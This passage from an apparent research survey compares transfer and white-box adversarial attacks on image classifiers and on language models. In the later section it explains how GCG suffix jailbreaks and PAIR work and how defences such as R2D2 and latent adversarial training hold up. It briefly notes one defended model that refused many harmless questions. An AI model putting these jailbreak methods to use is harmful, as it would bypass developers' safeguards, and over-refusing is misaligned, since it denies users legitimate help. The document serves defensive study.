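They also proved that in some problems no classifier can resist both kinds of change. In their artificial example, each input has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. A tiny ℓ∞ change can shift all the weak features until they point to the wrong class. An ℓ1 change can reverse the strong feature by altering it alone.

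After the ℓ∞ change, an input from the positive class has a strong feature that looks positive and weak features that look negative. An input from the negative class looks exactly the same after the ℓ1 change. Any classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong, so its accuracies under the two changes average 50%, which is no better than guessing. The trade-off is evidently less severe for photographs, since the network trained against both attacks reached 61.1%.

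Testing with PGD alone can make robustness seem to carry over to a threat model the network wasn't trained for. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network, trained against ℓ∞ changes, kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 limit, more than a network trained for that limit. Under an attack that uses no gradients, its accuracy was 14.0%. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. An ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient is zero until they cross it, so PGD can't use it to choose which pixels to change.

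Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that, on larger images, stronger training against one kind of change can reduce robustness to others. They trained models on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on six kinds of change that were absent from training, including warping and simulated fog and snow. A score of 100 means that a model does as well as models trained against the attack being tested.

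An ordinary model averaged 14.0 on the six unseen attacks, and training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 raised this to 42.2. When Kang and colleagues raised the limit to 32/255, the score under ℓ∞ attacks rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but the average on unseen attacks fell to 31.8. Anyone choosing by the ℓ∞ score alone would therefore have picked the model that did worse on the unseen attacks. Training against ℓ2 changes worked better on those attacks, raising the average to as much as 50.7. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to that training doubled the compute but raised the average only to 50.9.

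Recent work covers more types of perturbation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains models against ℓ∞ changes and evaluates them on 23 types of perturbation across six datasets. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks, 17 of which are changes such as fog, blur and wood textures, and notes that evaluations often still use a single type of attack.

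An attack outside the allowed set doesn't change the robust accuracy, but it may show that the developer chose the wrong threat model. If real attackers can rotate an image, high robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't show that the model can withstand their attacks.

### Models trained against a weak attack

"Adversarially trained" can describe very different models. Athalye and colleagues compare standard PGD training with a variant called cascade adversarial training. The variant trains on stored multi-step adversarial examples from an earlier model and uses only single-step attacks on the current one. At a perturbation budget of 0.015, or about 4/255, it had 16% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with over 70% for PGD training. A developer can therefore infer little about PGD training from an attack that gets past the variant.

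Research on transfer often uses weak targets. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer, with the kind of target used to support each. Five relied on undefended targets, three on targets trained with single-step FGSM, and only two on targets trained with PGD.

The inequality applies to these weaker models too, but their worst-case error is so high that the bound hardly limits an attacker. The single-step Inception v3, for example, had an error rate of 64.8% under a white-box attack that computes one gradient. A transfer attack that raises the model's error rate to 50% at the same budget causes fewer errors than that simple white-box attack did. Before drawing conclusions about adversarial training, a reader needs to know which attack the developers used in training, with how many steps and at what budget.

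### Why a failed transfer attack proves little

A transfer attack's success rate gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. If the attack fools the model on none of the 100 images, the worst-case error could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the attacker chose the changes using the surrogate, and other changes might fool the model.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and its loss under that attack. They describe a model whose accuracy hardly changed under a transfer attack, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

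More computation doesn't necessarily close this gap. A white-box attack searches the target's own loss surface, so extra steps can uncover more of the target's weaknesses. In a transfer attack, they only produce an image that fools the surrogate more thoroughly, and even a perfect attack on the surrogate may fail against the target unless the two models are similar. Uesato and colleagues therefore prefer gradient-free attacks on the target itself, which measure how its output changes as the input changes.

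The same model can look almost invulnerable or quite weak to transfer attacks, depending on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy to an attack from an ordinary network, but 23 points to one from a network trained the same way as itself. Testing with only the ordinary surrogate would have missed nearly all of that loss.

Carlini and colleagues recommend using a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data, to make a transfer test more informative. They also suggest trying a strong adversarially trained surrogate, building examples that fool several surrogates at once, and preferring examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence. If such an attack fails, that is better evidence that the target resists this kind of attacker, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the target's worst-case error.

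### Randomised defences

The inequality so far assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same image. Adversarially trained classifiers normally do, but some defences make a random choice for every input, such as how to resize it. An altered image then has a probability of fooling the model. Let ω stand for the random choice, which the attacker can't see in advance. The inequality becomes:

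$$\Pr_{\omega}\big[f_\omega(x_{\text{tr}})\neq y\big] \;\le\; \max_{x'\in S(x)} \Pr_{\omega}\big[f_\omega(x')\neq y\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} \mathbb{1}\big[f_\omega(x')\neq y\big]\Big]$$

The middle term is the correct limit for a transfer attack. It describes an attacker who knows how the defence makes its random choices but must pick one altered image before the defence chooses. The term on the right describes a stronger attacker, who sees the choice first. Suppose a defence picks one of two classifiers at random, and one change to the image fools only the first while another fools only the second. The attacker who must commit in advance succeeds half the time, while the one who sees the choice always succeeds.

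The restated inequality limits the average over many random choices, so a single test run can exceed it by luck. If the best possible attack has a 44% chance of succeeding on each of the 100 images, the number of successes in one run would typically vary by about 5 in either direction. A transfer attack that succeeds on 50 images in one run therefore no longer proves that 44 was an underestimate. But if it averages 50 over 100 runs, luck is not a plausible explanation.

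White-box attacks on a randomised defence also have to average over the random choices, because the gradient for one choice may be useless for the next. Athalye and colleagues tested a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had attacked it with a small set of fixed patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled new patterns at every step and averaged the gradients, which reduced accuracy to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

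The rule for counting a success has to match what an attacker could do. Someone who can submit the same image repeatedly may need only one error. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the random choices are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, that image would almost never count as a success. So a transfer rate measured under one rule and a white-box rate measured under the other can appear to contradict the inequality even when both measurements are correct.

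## How well do transfer attacks work against adversarially trained image classifiers?

When a classifier has been trained against a multi-step attack, transfer attacks built on ordinary networks fool it on only about 1% to 3% of images at the usual ImageNet perturbation budget of 4/255. Attacks built on another robust network succeed several times as often, but still less than half as often as white-box attacks. Some papers report success rates of 90% or more against "adversarially trained" models, but most of the difference comes from their choice of targets and budgets.

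### Why adversarial examples transfer

An attack built on one network works on another if the two networks respond to similar changes. Suppose an attacker takes one small step along the sign of the surrogate's gradient, s, while the target's own gradient is g. To a first approximation, the target's loss rises by this fraction of what a white-box step of the same size would achieve:

$$\frac{\sum_i g_i \,\mathrm{sign}(s_i)}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

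If all entries of g have the same magnitude and the two gradients have the same sign on a share p of the pixel values, the transfer attack has 2p − 1 times the effect of a white-box attack. Matching signs on 55% of the values therefore give a tenth of the white-box effect. That can be enough against an ordinary network, because a white-box attack raises its loss far more than is needed to change the prediction. A white-box attack raises a robust network's loss much less, so a tenth of that increase rarely changes the prediction.

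The gradients are similar partly because networks trained on the same photographs learn many of the same patterns, including faint ones that people don't notice but that correlate with a label. An attack that alters such a pattern can fool every network that relies on it. Adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on these fragile patterns, which would explain why attacks built on ordinary networks often have little effect on it.

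In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, to compare how two versions of the same network classified an image of an ostrich. The adversarially trained version relied on the bird's head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. A few pictures can't establish a general rule, but the difference fits the idea that robust networks share features that ordinary networks use less.

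### Methods that improve transfer

Running PGD for longer on a surrogate mostly fits the attack more closely to that surrogate. Methods for better transfer are designed to prevent this, usually by averaging gradients so that peculiarities of one network's gradient at one point in input space cancel out.

The simplest method adds momentum, which averages over the attack's own earlier steps:

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_t)\big)$$

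The factor μ sets how much of the earlier direction carries over, and is usually 1. Djilani and colleagues report that momentum raised the success rate of multi-step attacks on ordinary networks from 30–40% to over 70%.

Input transformations average over altered copies of the image instead. At each step, the attack applies N random transformations Tᵢ and looks for one change δ that works on all of them:

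$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(T_i(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

Some early transfer attacks resized and padded the image at random, or blurred the gradient, which has much the same effect as averaging over shifted copies. Admix blends in small portions of other images. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) stretches and shrinks parts of the image, then tilts the whole picture as if viewed from an angle. The attack fooled an ordinary vision transformer on 63.0% of images, using a small ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ten copies per step. With 101 copies it succeeded on 76.1%, but the time per image rose from 0.21 to 1.85 seconds.

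An attacker with several surrogates can use the same formula with a different network in each term. Some methods imitate this with a single network. GHOST randomly changes the strength of the network's skip connections, which carry signals past some of its layers, so every step attacks a slightly different version. LGV trains the surrogate for five more epochs at a high learning rate and saves 40 sets of weights along the way.

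The attack in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for altered images in a broad region of high loss, on the theory that a small difference between surrogate and target then matters less. It computes 800 gradients per image (four at each of 20 nearby points in each of ten steps), while ten-step PGD computes ten. Simple averaging over nearby points accounts for most of its success. With an Inception v3 as the surrogate, an attack using momentum and averaging over 20 random neighbours fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 79.9% of images, and the paper's additions raised this to 90.1%.

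A larger surrogate isn't necessarily better. Liu and colleagues' attack fooled an ordinary Inception v3 on 96.3% of images when built on a ResNet-18, but on 90.2% when built on the much deeper ResNet-101.

### Where the 90% figures come from

Both papers test their attacks on defended models with a budget of 16/255. The table compares their results when the only surrogate is an ordinary Inception v3.

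| Target | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional networks | 87.6–96.4% | 87.4–95.4% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception networks | 89.7–96.2% | 50.9–73.2% |
| Network labelled as trained by Mądry and colleagues' recipe | 43.0% | not tested |

Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeds more than 90% of the time against some defences that alter the image before classifying it, such as random resizing and padding. Only Liu and colleagues reach 90% against targets labelled as adversarially trained, and those targets are the Inception networks from Tramèr and colleagues' work on ensemble adversarial training. Those networks were trained on single-step attacks, and an earlier transfer attack had already defeated Tramèr and colleagues' best model by 2020. Liu and colleagues' attack is stronger than earlier ones, but their result on these networks doesn't show how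 well it works against multi-step adversarial training.

Liu and colleagues' attack was about as successful against these adversarially trained networks as against ordinary ones, but Zhang and colleagues' attack was clearly less successful against them. Zhang and colleagues also tried three other surrogates and a fourth adversarially trained Inception network, with success rates of 44.7% to 75.7%.

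The 43.0% is more relevant but hard to interpret. The paper doesn't report the target's training budget, its accuracy on unaltered images, or whether the success rate excludes images that the target already misclassified. Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers often misclassify a third of unaltered images, so existing errors could make up a good part of the figure. All six attacks in the comparison scored between 37.8% and 43.0% on this target, which would make sense if each score included the same large set of existing errors.

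Differences in perturbation budget also make the comparison harder. Even a high success rate at 16/255 would be little evidence about whether a model resists changes of up to 4/255, the limit that RobustBench uses on ImageNet.

### The same kinds of attack at 4/255

Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks under RobustBench's conditions, on 5,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. Nine were pure transfer attacks, including momentum, Admix, GHOST and LGV, all built on an ordinary WideResNet-50-2. Four also sent queries to the target:

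- Square changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It needs the target's confidence scores.
- SignFlip reverses the direction of randomly chosen pixel changes. It needs only the target's label.
- BASES builds its attack on ten surrogates and uses the target's replies to adjust how much weight each one gets.
- TREMBA trains a generator of adversarial changes on four surrogates, then uses queries to search for the generator input that works best on the target.

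The main comparison is between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The table also includes the most robust model in the study, a Swin-L vision transformer trained with large-scale pretraining and heavy data augmentation. AutoAttack is the white-box attack used for comparison.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
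| Momentum | 57.8% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| GHOST | 64.5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| SignFlip | under 40% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square | unclear | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | not reported | 43.8% | 26.0% |

Each of the nine pure transfer attacks fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on between 1.0% and 2.9% of images. LGV, the strongest, fooled it on roughly one fifteenth as many images as AutoAttack did. The model was vulnerable on many more images than the transfer attacks showed, because changes that fooled an ordinary surrogate seldom fooled it too.

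Square, which used up to 1,000 queries per image and no surrogate, did much better, finding more than a third as many failures as AutoAttack. A developer who tested this model only with transfer attacks would have missed most of the risk from an outsider who can see confidence scores.

These success rates measure how often an attack changes the model's prediction. Robust accuracy also counts as errors the images that a model gets wrong without any attack, so the ResNet-50's robust accuracy is only 35.0% even though AutoAttack's success rate is 43.8%.

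When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the computation for the BASES and TREMBA attacks, success rates against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 hardly improved, reaching only 2.6% and 5.2%.

### Larger budgets

The same attacks work better when they may change the image more, but the gap between the two ResNet-50s remains wide:

| Budget | LGV: ordinary | LGV: robust | BASES: ordinary | BASES: robust | TREMBA: ordinary | TREMBA: robust |
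|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.1% | 1.3% | 81.1% | 2.8% | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| 8/255 | 98.1% | 5.3% | 96.1% | 5.1% | 99.5% | 9.5% |
| 16/255 | 99.7% | 15.2% | 99.6% | 13.8% | 99.8% | 32.7% |

With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the pure transfer attacks fooled the robust ResNet-50 on roughly 10% to 18% of images. Running LGV for five times as many steps raised its success rate only from 15.2% to 16.4%. TREMBA, which also queries the target model, went from 32.7% to 37.8% when the number of queries was doubled.

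These rates are far below the 43.0% that Liu and colleagues report for their PGD-trained target at the same budget. Liu and colleagues' attack is newer and may well be stronger, but the targets also differ, and Djilani and colleagues' measure excludes errors the model made before the attack. Without a test of both attacks on the same model, we can't tell how much each difference matters.

Some of Djilani and colleagues' own figures disagree with one another:

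- LGV's success rate against the robust ResNet-50 at 4/255 is 1.33% in two tables and 2.92% in three others, so it differs between the tables above as well.
- Admix's success rate against the ordinary ResNet-50 is 77.9% in one table and 99.95% in another.
- The introduction describes LGV as dropping from 87.39% to 2.17% under adversarial training. The first figure is for an ordinary ResNet-50 and the second for a robust ResNet-18, so the comparison mixes two network designs.
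- A success rate of 79% for Square appears once as a result at 16/255 and once as the starting point of the drop to 16.06%.

The first three don't affect the conclusion, since LGV stays below 3% in every version. The last could matter. If 79% is Square's success rate against the robust model at 16/255, a black-box attack can defeat that model on most images at four times the usual budget, though this wouldn't change the claim at 4/255.

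### Do better defences resist transfer better?

Djilani and colleagues next tested nine defended models from RobustBench, on which AutoAttack's success rate ranged from 25.5% to 50.5%, and added a tenth transfer attack. Against the four models trained with heavy augmentation and pretraining, no pure transfer attack built on ordinary networks succeeded more than 1.2% of the time at a perturbation limit of 4/255. At 16/255, the highest success rate was 7.5%. Models that resist AutoAttack better therefore tend to resist transfer attacks better.

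Network size made less difference. Among three networks with standard adversarial training, AutoAttack's success rate fell from 50.5% on a ResNet-18 to 42.9% on a WideResNet-50-2, while LGV's rose slightly, from 2.3% to 2.6%. LGV already failed on more than 97% of images, so a larger network could lower its success rate only slightly.

One model did worse against transfer attacks than its AutoAttack result would suggest. It combines a robust Swin-L with an ordinary ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to improve clean accuracy. AutoAttack fooled the combined model on 25.5% of images, about the same as the Swin-L alone. But the momentum attack succeeded on 2.0% of images, compared with 0.6% for the Swin-L, and BASES succeeded on 4.8%, compared with 1.3%. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ConvNeXt makes the model more vulnerable because it resembles the attackers' surrogates. The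 rates are still low, but they show that AutoAttack doesn't perfectly rank models by their resistance to transfer attacks.

### Attacks built on robust surrogates

The attacks so far have all used ordinary networks as surrogates, which makes the attacker's task harder than necessary. Attackers can download many robust models for free, and Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests had already shown how much a robust surrogate can help.

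Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 and compared it with an ordinary network of the same design. For BASES, they replaced the ten ordinary surrogates with this robust network and a robust Swin-B. All attacks had a budget of 4/255.

| Target | GHOST: ordinary surrogate | GHOST: robust surrogate | BASES: ordinary surrogates | BASES: robust surrogates | AutoAttack |
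|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.4% | 18.0% | 81.1% | 17.9% | not reported |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 1.1% | 14.2% | 2.4% | 12.0% | 50.5% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.5% | 9.2% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Robust Swin-L with an ordinary ConvNeXt | 1.7% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 11.8% | 25.5% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% | 1.26% | 12.55% | 26.0% |

Changing the surrogate made GHOST about 15 times as successful against the robust Swin-L, and BASES about ten times as successful. Across all the attacks and robust targets, the success rate rose by an average of about 6.4 percentage points. A defender who tests a robust model only with ordinary surrogates can therefore underestimate the success rate of this kind of attack by a factor of ten.

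The improved attacks still found at most about half as many failures as AutoAttack, as expected from the inequality between transfer and worst-case error. The result for BASES on Swin-L also depends on a favourable choice of surrogates, which included Swin-B, a smaller model that the same researchers had trained with the same recipe. BASES also queries the target, unlike a pure transfer attack.

With ordinary surrogates, the model that combines a robust Swin-L with an ordinary ConvNeXt was easier to fool than the Swin-L alone. With robust surrogates, GHOST succeeded less often on the combined model than on the Swin-L alone, and BASES also did slightly worse. The ConvNeXt evidently helps attackers whose surrogates resemble it and hinders those whose surrogates don't.

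Similar gradients may explain the whole pattern. Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the networks differed greatly in design and size.

LGV was an exception, since a robust surrogate raised its success rate against Swin-L only from 1.1% to 1.6%. LGV retrains its surrogate at a high learning rate before the attack, and Djilani and colleagues suspected that this destroyed the surrogate's robustness. They tested ten of the retrained networks with AutoAttack, and all had a robust accuracy of 0%, while ten GHOST versions of the same surrogate averaged 51.5%. The retraining had in effect turned the robust surrogate back into an ordinary one, and LGV still fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.3% of images.

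### Do robust surrogates also work against ordinary models?

To choose an effective surrogate model in Djilani and colleagues' tests, an attacker had to guess correctly whether the target was robust. Using robust surrogates against the ordinary ResNet-50 lowered the attack success rate by an average of 35 percentage points. Awad and colleagues reported conflicting results.

The researchers adversarially trained 36 network designs on ImageNet, from small MobileNets to large vision transformers, and compared them with published versions trained normally. Testing every pair would have taken too much computation, so they chose four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, using both versions of each. They attacked 2,000 images with a method that combines momentum with integrated gradients, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy,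 so lower figures mean a more successful attack. The averages for unattacked images come from the results for individual targets.

| Targets | No attack | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

The bottom row is consistent with the findings of Djilani and colleagues. Attacks from ordinary surrogates lowered the robust targets' accuracy by 16 points, while attacks from robust surrogates lowered it by 51. Attacks also worked better when the surrogate and target had similar designs. Robust convolutional targets averaged 9.0% accuracy when the surrogate was also robust and convolutional, but kept 23.8% when it was a robust vision transformer.

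The two studies conflict in the top row. Robust surrogates were also somewhat better on average against ordinary targets, and the robust version of a surrogate produced stronger attacks in 27 of the 32 pairings. In most of the exceptions, the surrogate and target came from the same family, such as a small and a large EfficientNet.

The conflict could be explained by how robust the surrogates were. Awad and colleagues trained theirs with the "free" method at a budget of only 2/255, which made them mildly robust, while Djilani and colleagues chose one of the strongest suitable models on RobustBench. A little adversarial training may lead a network to rely on widely shared features without making it too different from an ordinary network. Djilani and colleagues also distinguish their work on "extremely robust models" from earlier research on mildly robust ones.

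The two studies also used different attack budgets, 4/255 and 16/255. At 4/255, a strongly robust surrogate is hard to fool, so the attack may produce an image that fools neither network. At 16/255, the attack can change the image enough to fool the surrogate and often the target too. Neither study varied the surrogate's robustness and the attack budget together, so both explanations remain untested. An attacker who doesn't know how a target was trained could try both kinds of surrogate.

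Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may put everyone at risk, because each robust model a developer releases gives attackers a better surrogate. There is good evidence that robust models make better surrogates. The study's results might also suggest that adversarial training leaves a model more vulnerable to attack than ordinary training does, since robust targets kept 13.2% accuracy under the strongest attacks, while ordinary targets kept 26.6%.

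That comparison depends on a budget of 16/255, eight times the one used in training. In Awad and colleagues' white-box tests, PGD at only 5/255 cut the eight robust targets' accuracy to between 6.3% and 12.8%, so they had no robustness left against a transfer attack at 16/255.

At 4/255, Djilani and colleagues found a large benefit from adversarial training even when the attacker had robust surrogates. In their comparison of ordinary and robust surrogates, the most successful attack fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 89.6% of images. No attack fooled the robust ResNet-18, the weakest of the defended models in the study, on more than 14.4%.

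## Do the same costs and failures appear in language models?

Both problems are worse in language models. Attacking text takes far more computation than attacking an image, so it is rarely practical for developers to run a full attack at every training update. The protection is also less dependable. An image classifier trained against PGD has largely kept its measured robustness against new attacks that stay within the same limit on changes to the image, but a language model that resists one kind of attack may fail on every request under another.

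Most of these attacks are jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and researchers usually have another language model judge the replies.

### Why text takes longer to attack

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 to 150,000. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can compute the gradient for these numbers, just as for pixels. But the attacker has to submit text, and a small step along the gradient almost never lands on the embedding of another token.

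The standard white-box attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request and searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to start its answer by agreeing. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁸⁹ possible 20-token suffixes, so GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

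Each of those trial runs takes a forward pass. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts a GCG step with 128 trial swaps as about 131 forward passes and a PGD step as about three, so a GCG step takes more than 40 times as much computation. The search also needs many steps. In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 18 attacks on 33 language models, a single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights takes 20 minutes on an A100 GPU.

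Text also lacks a natural perturbation budget. The attacker can usually write anything that fits in the model's input, so the set of allowed inputs is too large and varied to search well. The worst case still limits what a transfer attack can achieve, but no one can measure that worst case with much confidence. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues note in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) that jailbreak research has no equivalent of AutoAttack.

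### R2D2: training against a text attack

Mazeika and colleagues also proposed a way to train against GCG, called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). Their training run used 500 updates, each with eight attacked prompts. At 20 minutes per attack, starting every attack from scratch would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves them gradually. Before each update, the program draws eight prompts from the pool, runs five GCG steps on each against the current model, and puts them back. Over the whole run, each place in the pool gets about 111 search steps on average. Every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. "Free" training on images gave Mazeika and colleagues the idea of reusing attacks.

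The loss for an attacked prompt x has three parts:

$$-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)\;+\;L_{\text{normal}}$$

Here f is the probability that the model gives a particular reply, and t is the compliant reply that the attack is meant to produce. The first term makes that reply less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. The last term is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

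Adversarial training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. The GCG attack then succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, previously one of the most resistant models. The trained model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, while a comparable model without the defence scored 6.5.

R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack in the comparison, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG. One of these was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until the target complies. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that developers may need to train against several different attacks, which would take even more computation.

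### Training on shorter suffixes

One way to reduce the work is to search for shorter suffixes. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on suffixes of length about √M is enough to protect against suffixes of length M.

Their proof concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot. The model is a transformer with a single layer and no nonlinear functions. Its input is a list of N solved examples from a linear regression problem and one unsolved example, for which it has to predict the answer. The attacker adds M more solved examples and can shift the input values of each by up to a fixed distance. If each example has d input values, the average error under attack is at most:

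$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. It stays the same if the training suffix doubles in length and the attacker's suffix quadruples, which explains the square root.

The result assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the original input and that the allowed shift grows as √d. The proof covers a model trained on an upper bound of the adversarial loss, because the loss itself was too hard to analyse. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't imply that 10 training tokens are enough against a 100-token suffix.

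Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights against GCG, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120. For GCG, the success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the square root is the right form, since success would probably also correlate with other ratios that rise with the attacker's length and fall with the training length. For two other suffix attacks, the pattern appeared on only some models. Another two rarely succeeded after training, so there was little variation in their success rates to correlate with the ratio.

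Training on shorter suffixes saves a moderate amount of time. Training on 20-token suffixes took 12 to 14 hours, depending on the model, while training on 50-token suffixes took 18 to 20. Even the shorter training reduced the success of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every experiment.

Training on longer suffixes didn't give more protection against PAIR, an attack that doesn't use a suffix. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token ones. The square-root rule is therefore a guide to suffix attacks, not to jailbreaks in general.

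### Attacking the numbers inside the model

Most recent methods avoid the search for tokens altogether. Continuous adversarial training, proposed by Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues in 2024, changes the embeddings directly. These are ordinary numbers, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. For a harmful request x, the attack looks for small changes δ that make a harmful reply y as likely as possible:

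$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

E(x) is the list of embeddings, and the change to each one has length at most ε. The training program then updates the model to make a safe reply more likely than the harmful one despite these changes, and also trains it on normal conversations.

The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against real jailbreaks. One intuition is that replacing a token also moves an embedding, so a model that resists every small move should resist some replacements too. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, support this with a proof for the same kind of simplified transformer. Their upper bound on the error under attack falls as the change allowed to the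 embeddings during training grows.

Latent adversarial training works the same way but changes the activations, the numbers that one of the model's later layers passes to the next. A third approach, MixAT, combines attacks on embeddings with some attacks on real text.

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on 40 harmful requests with four kinds of attack: the plain request, jailbreaks written by people, GCG and another automated search. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, the average success rate was 85.6% without a defence. It fell to 5% for a published model with continuous training and 7.5% when the researchers repeated the training themselves. With MixAT it was 1.25%, so adding some real text seems to help. GCG, the strongest attack, still succeeded on 15% of requests against the published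 continuous model and 22.5% against the researchers' repeated version.

Zhang and colleagues improved the results further by giving more weight to the examples on which the attack did best. But low attack success rates can come from refusing too much. One of their versions of Llama-3-8B resisted every attack but answered only 65% of a set of simple, harmless questions.

### Low-rank updates and a smaller surrogate

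Latent adversarial training does not search for tokens, but He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step PGD attack still accounts for about two-thirds of its computation. In July 2026 they reported a method that cuts the operations per training step by 29.6% on average, with some loss of robustness.

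One way the method saves work is by freezing the model's original weights and training only a small correction to the activations at one layer. The correction is low-rank, which means it can change the activations in only a limited number of directions (64 in the tests). For Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves roughly half a million numbers to train instead of 8 billion.

The correction has to cover enough of the text. On the smallest model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the method corrected only the last token and 26% when it corrected the last 20. He and colleagues proved that correcting only the last token is not enough in general, because later layers combine information from all tokens and can reintroduce the attacker's changes.

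To reduce the computation the attack needs, the method runs PGD on a smaller copy of the model and applies the resulting changes to the full one. This is a transfer attack in which the defender controls both the surrogate and the target. In certain layers, the surrogate leaves out a quarter of the neurons, chosen because they have little effect on the loss. On the smallest model, this cut the computation per step by about 20% and raised GCG's success rate after training from 26% to 33%. The success rate rose to 89% when the surrogate left out half of the neurons, and to 95% when it left out a random quarter. If the attack transfers badly, the full model learns almost nothing from it.

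He and colleagues tested classifiers built from language models, rather than chatbots. The table shows their results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each cell gives the operations per training step in trillions, then GCG's success rate. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 97% to 99% of the time.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 3,750 (58%) | 331 (35%) | 162 (19%) |
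| Continuous | 185 (8%) | 76 (35%) | 32 (19%) |
| Latent | 167 (2%) | 66 (10%) | 29 (14%) |
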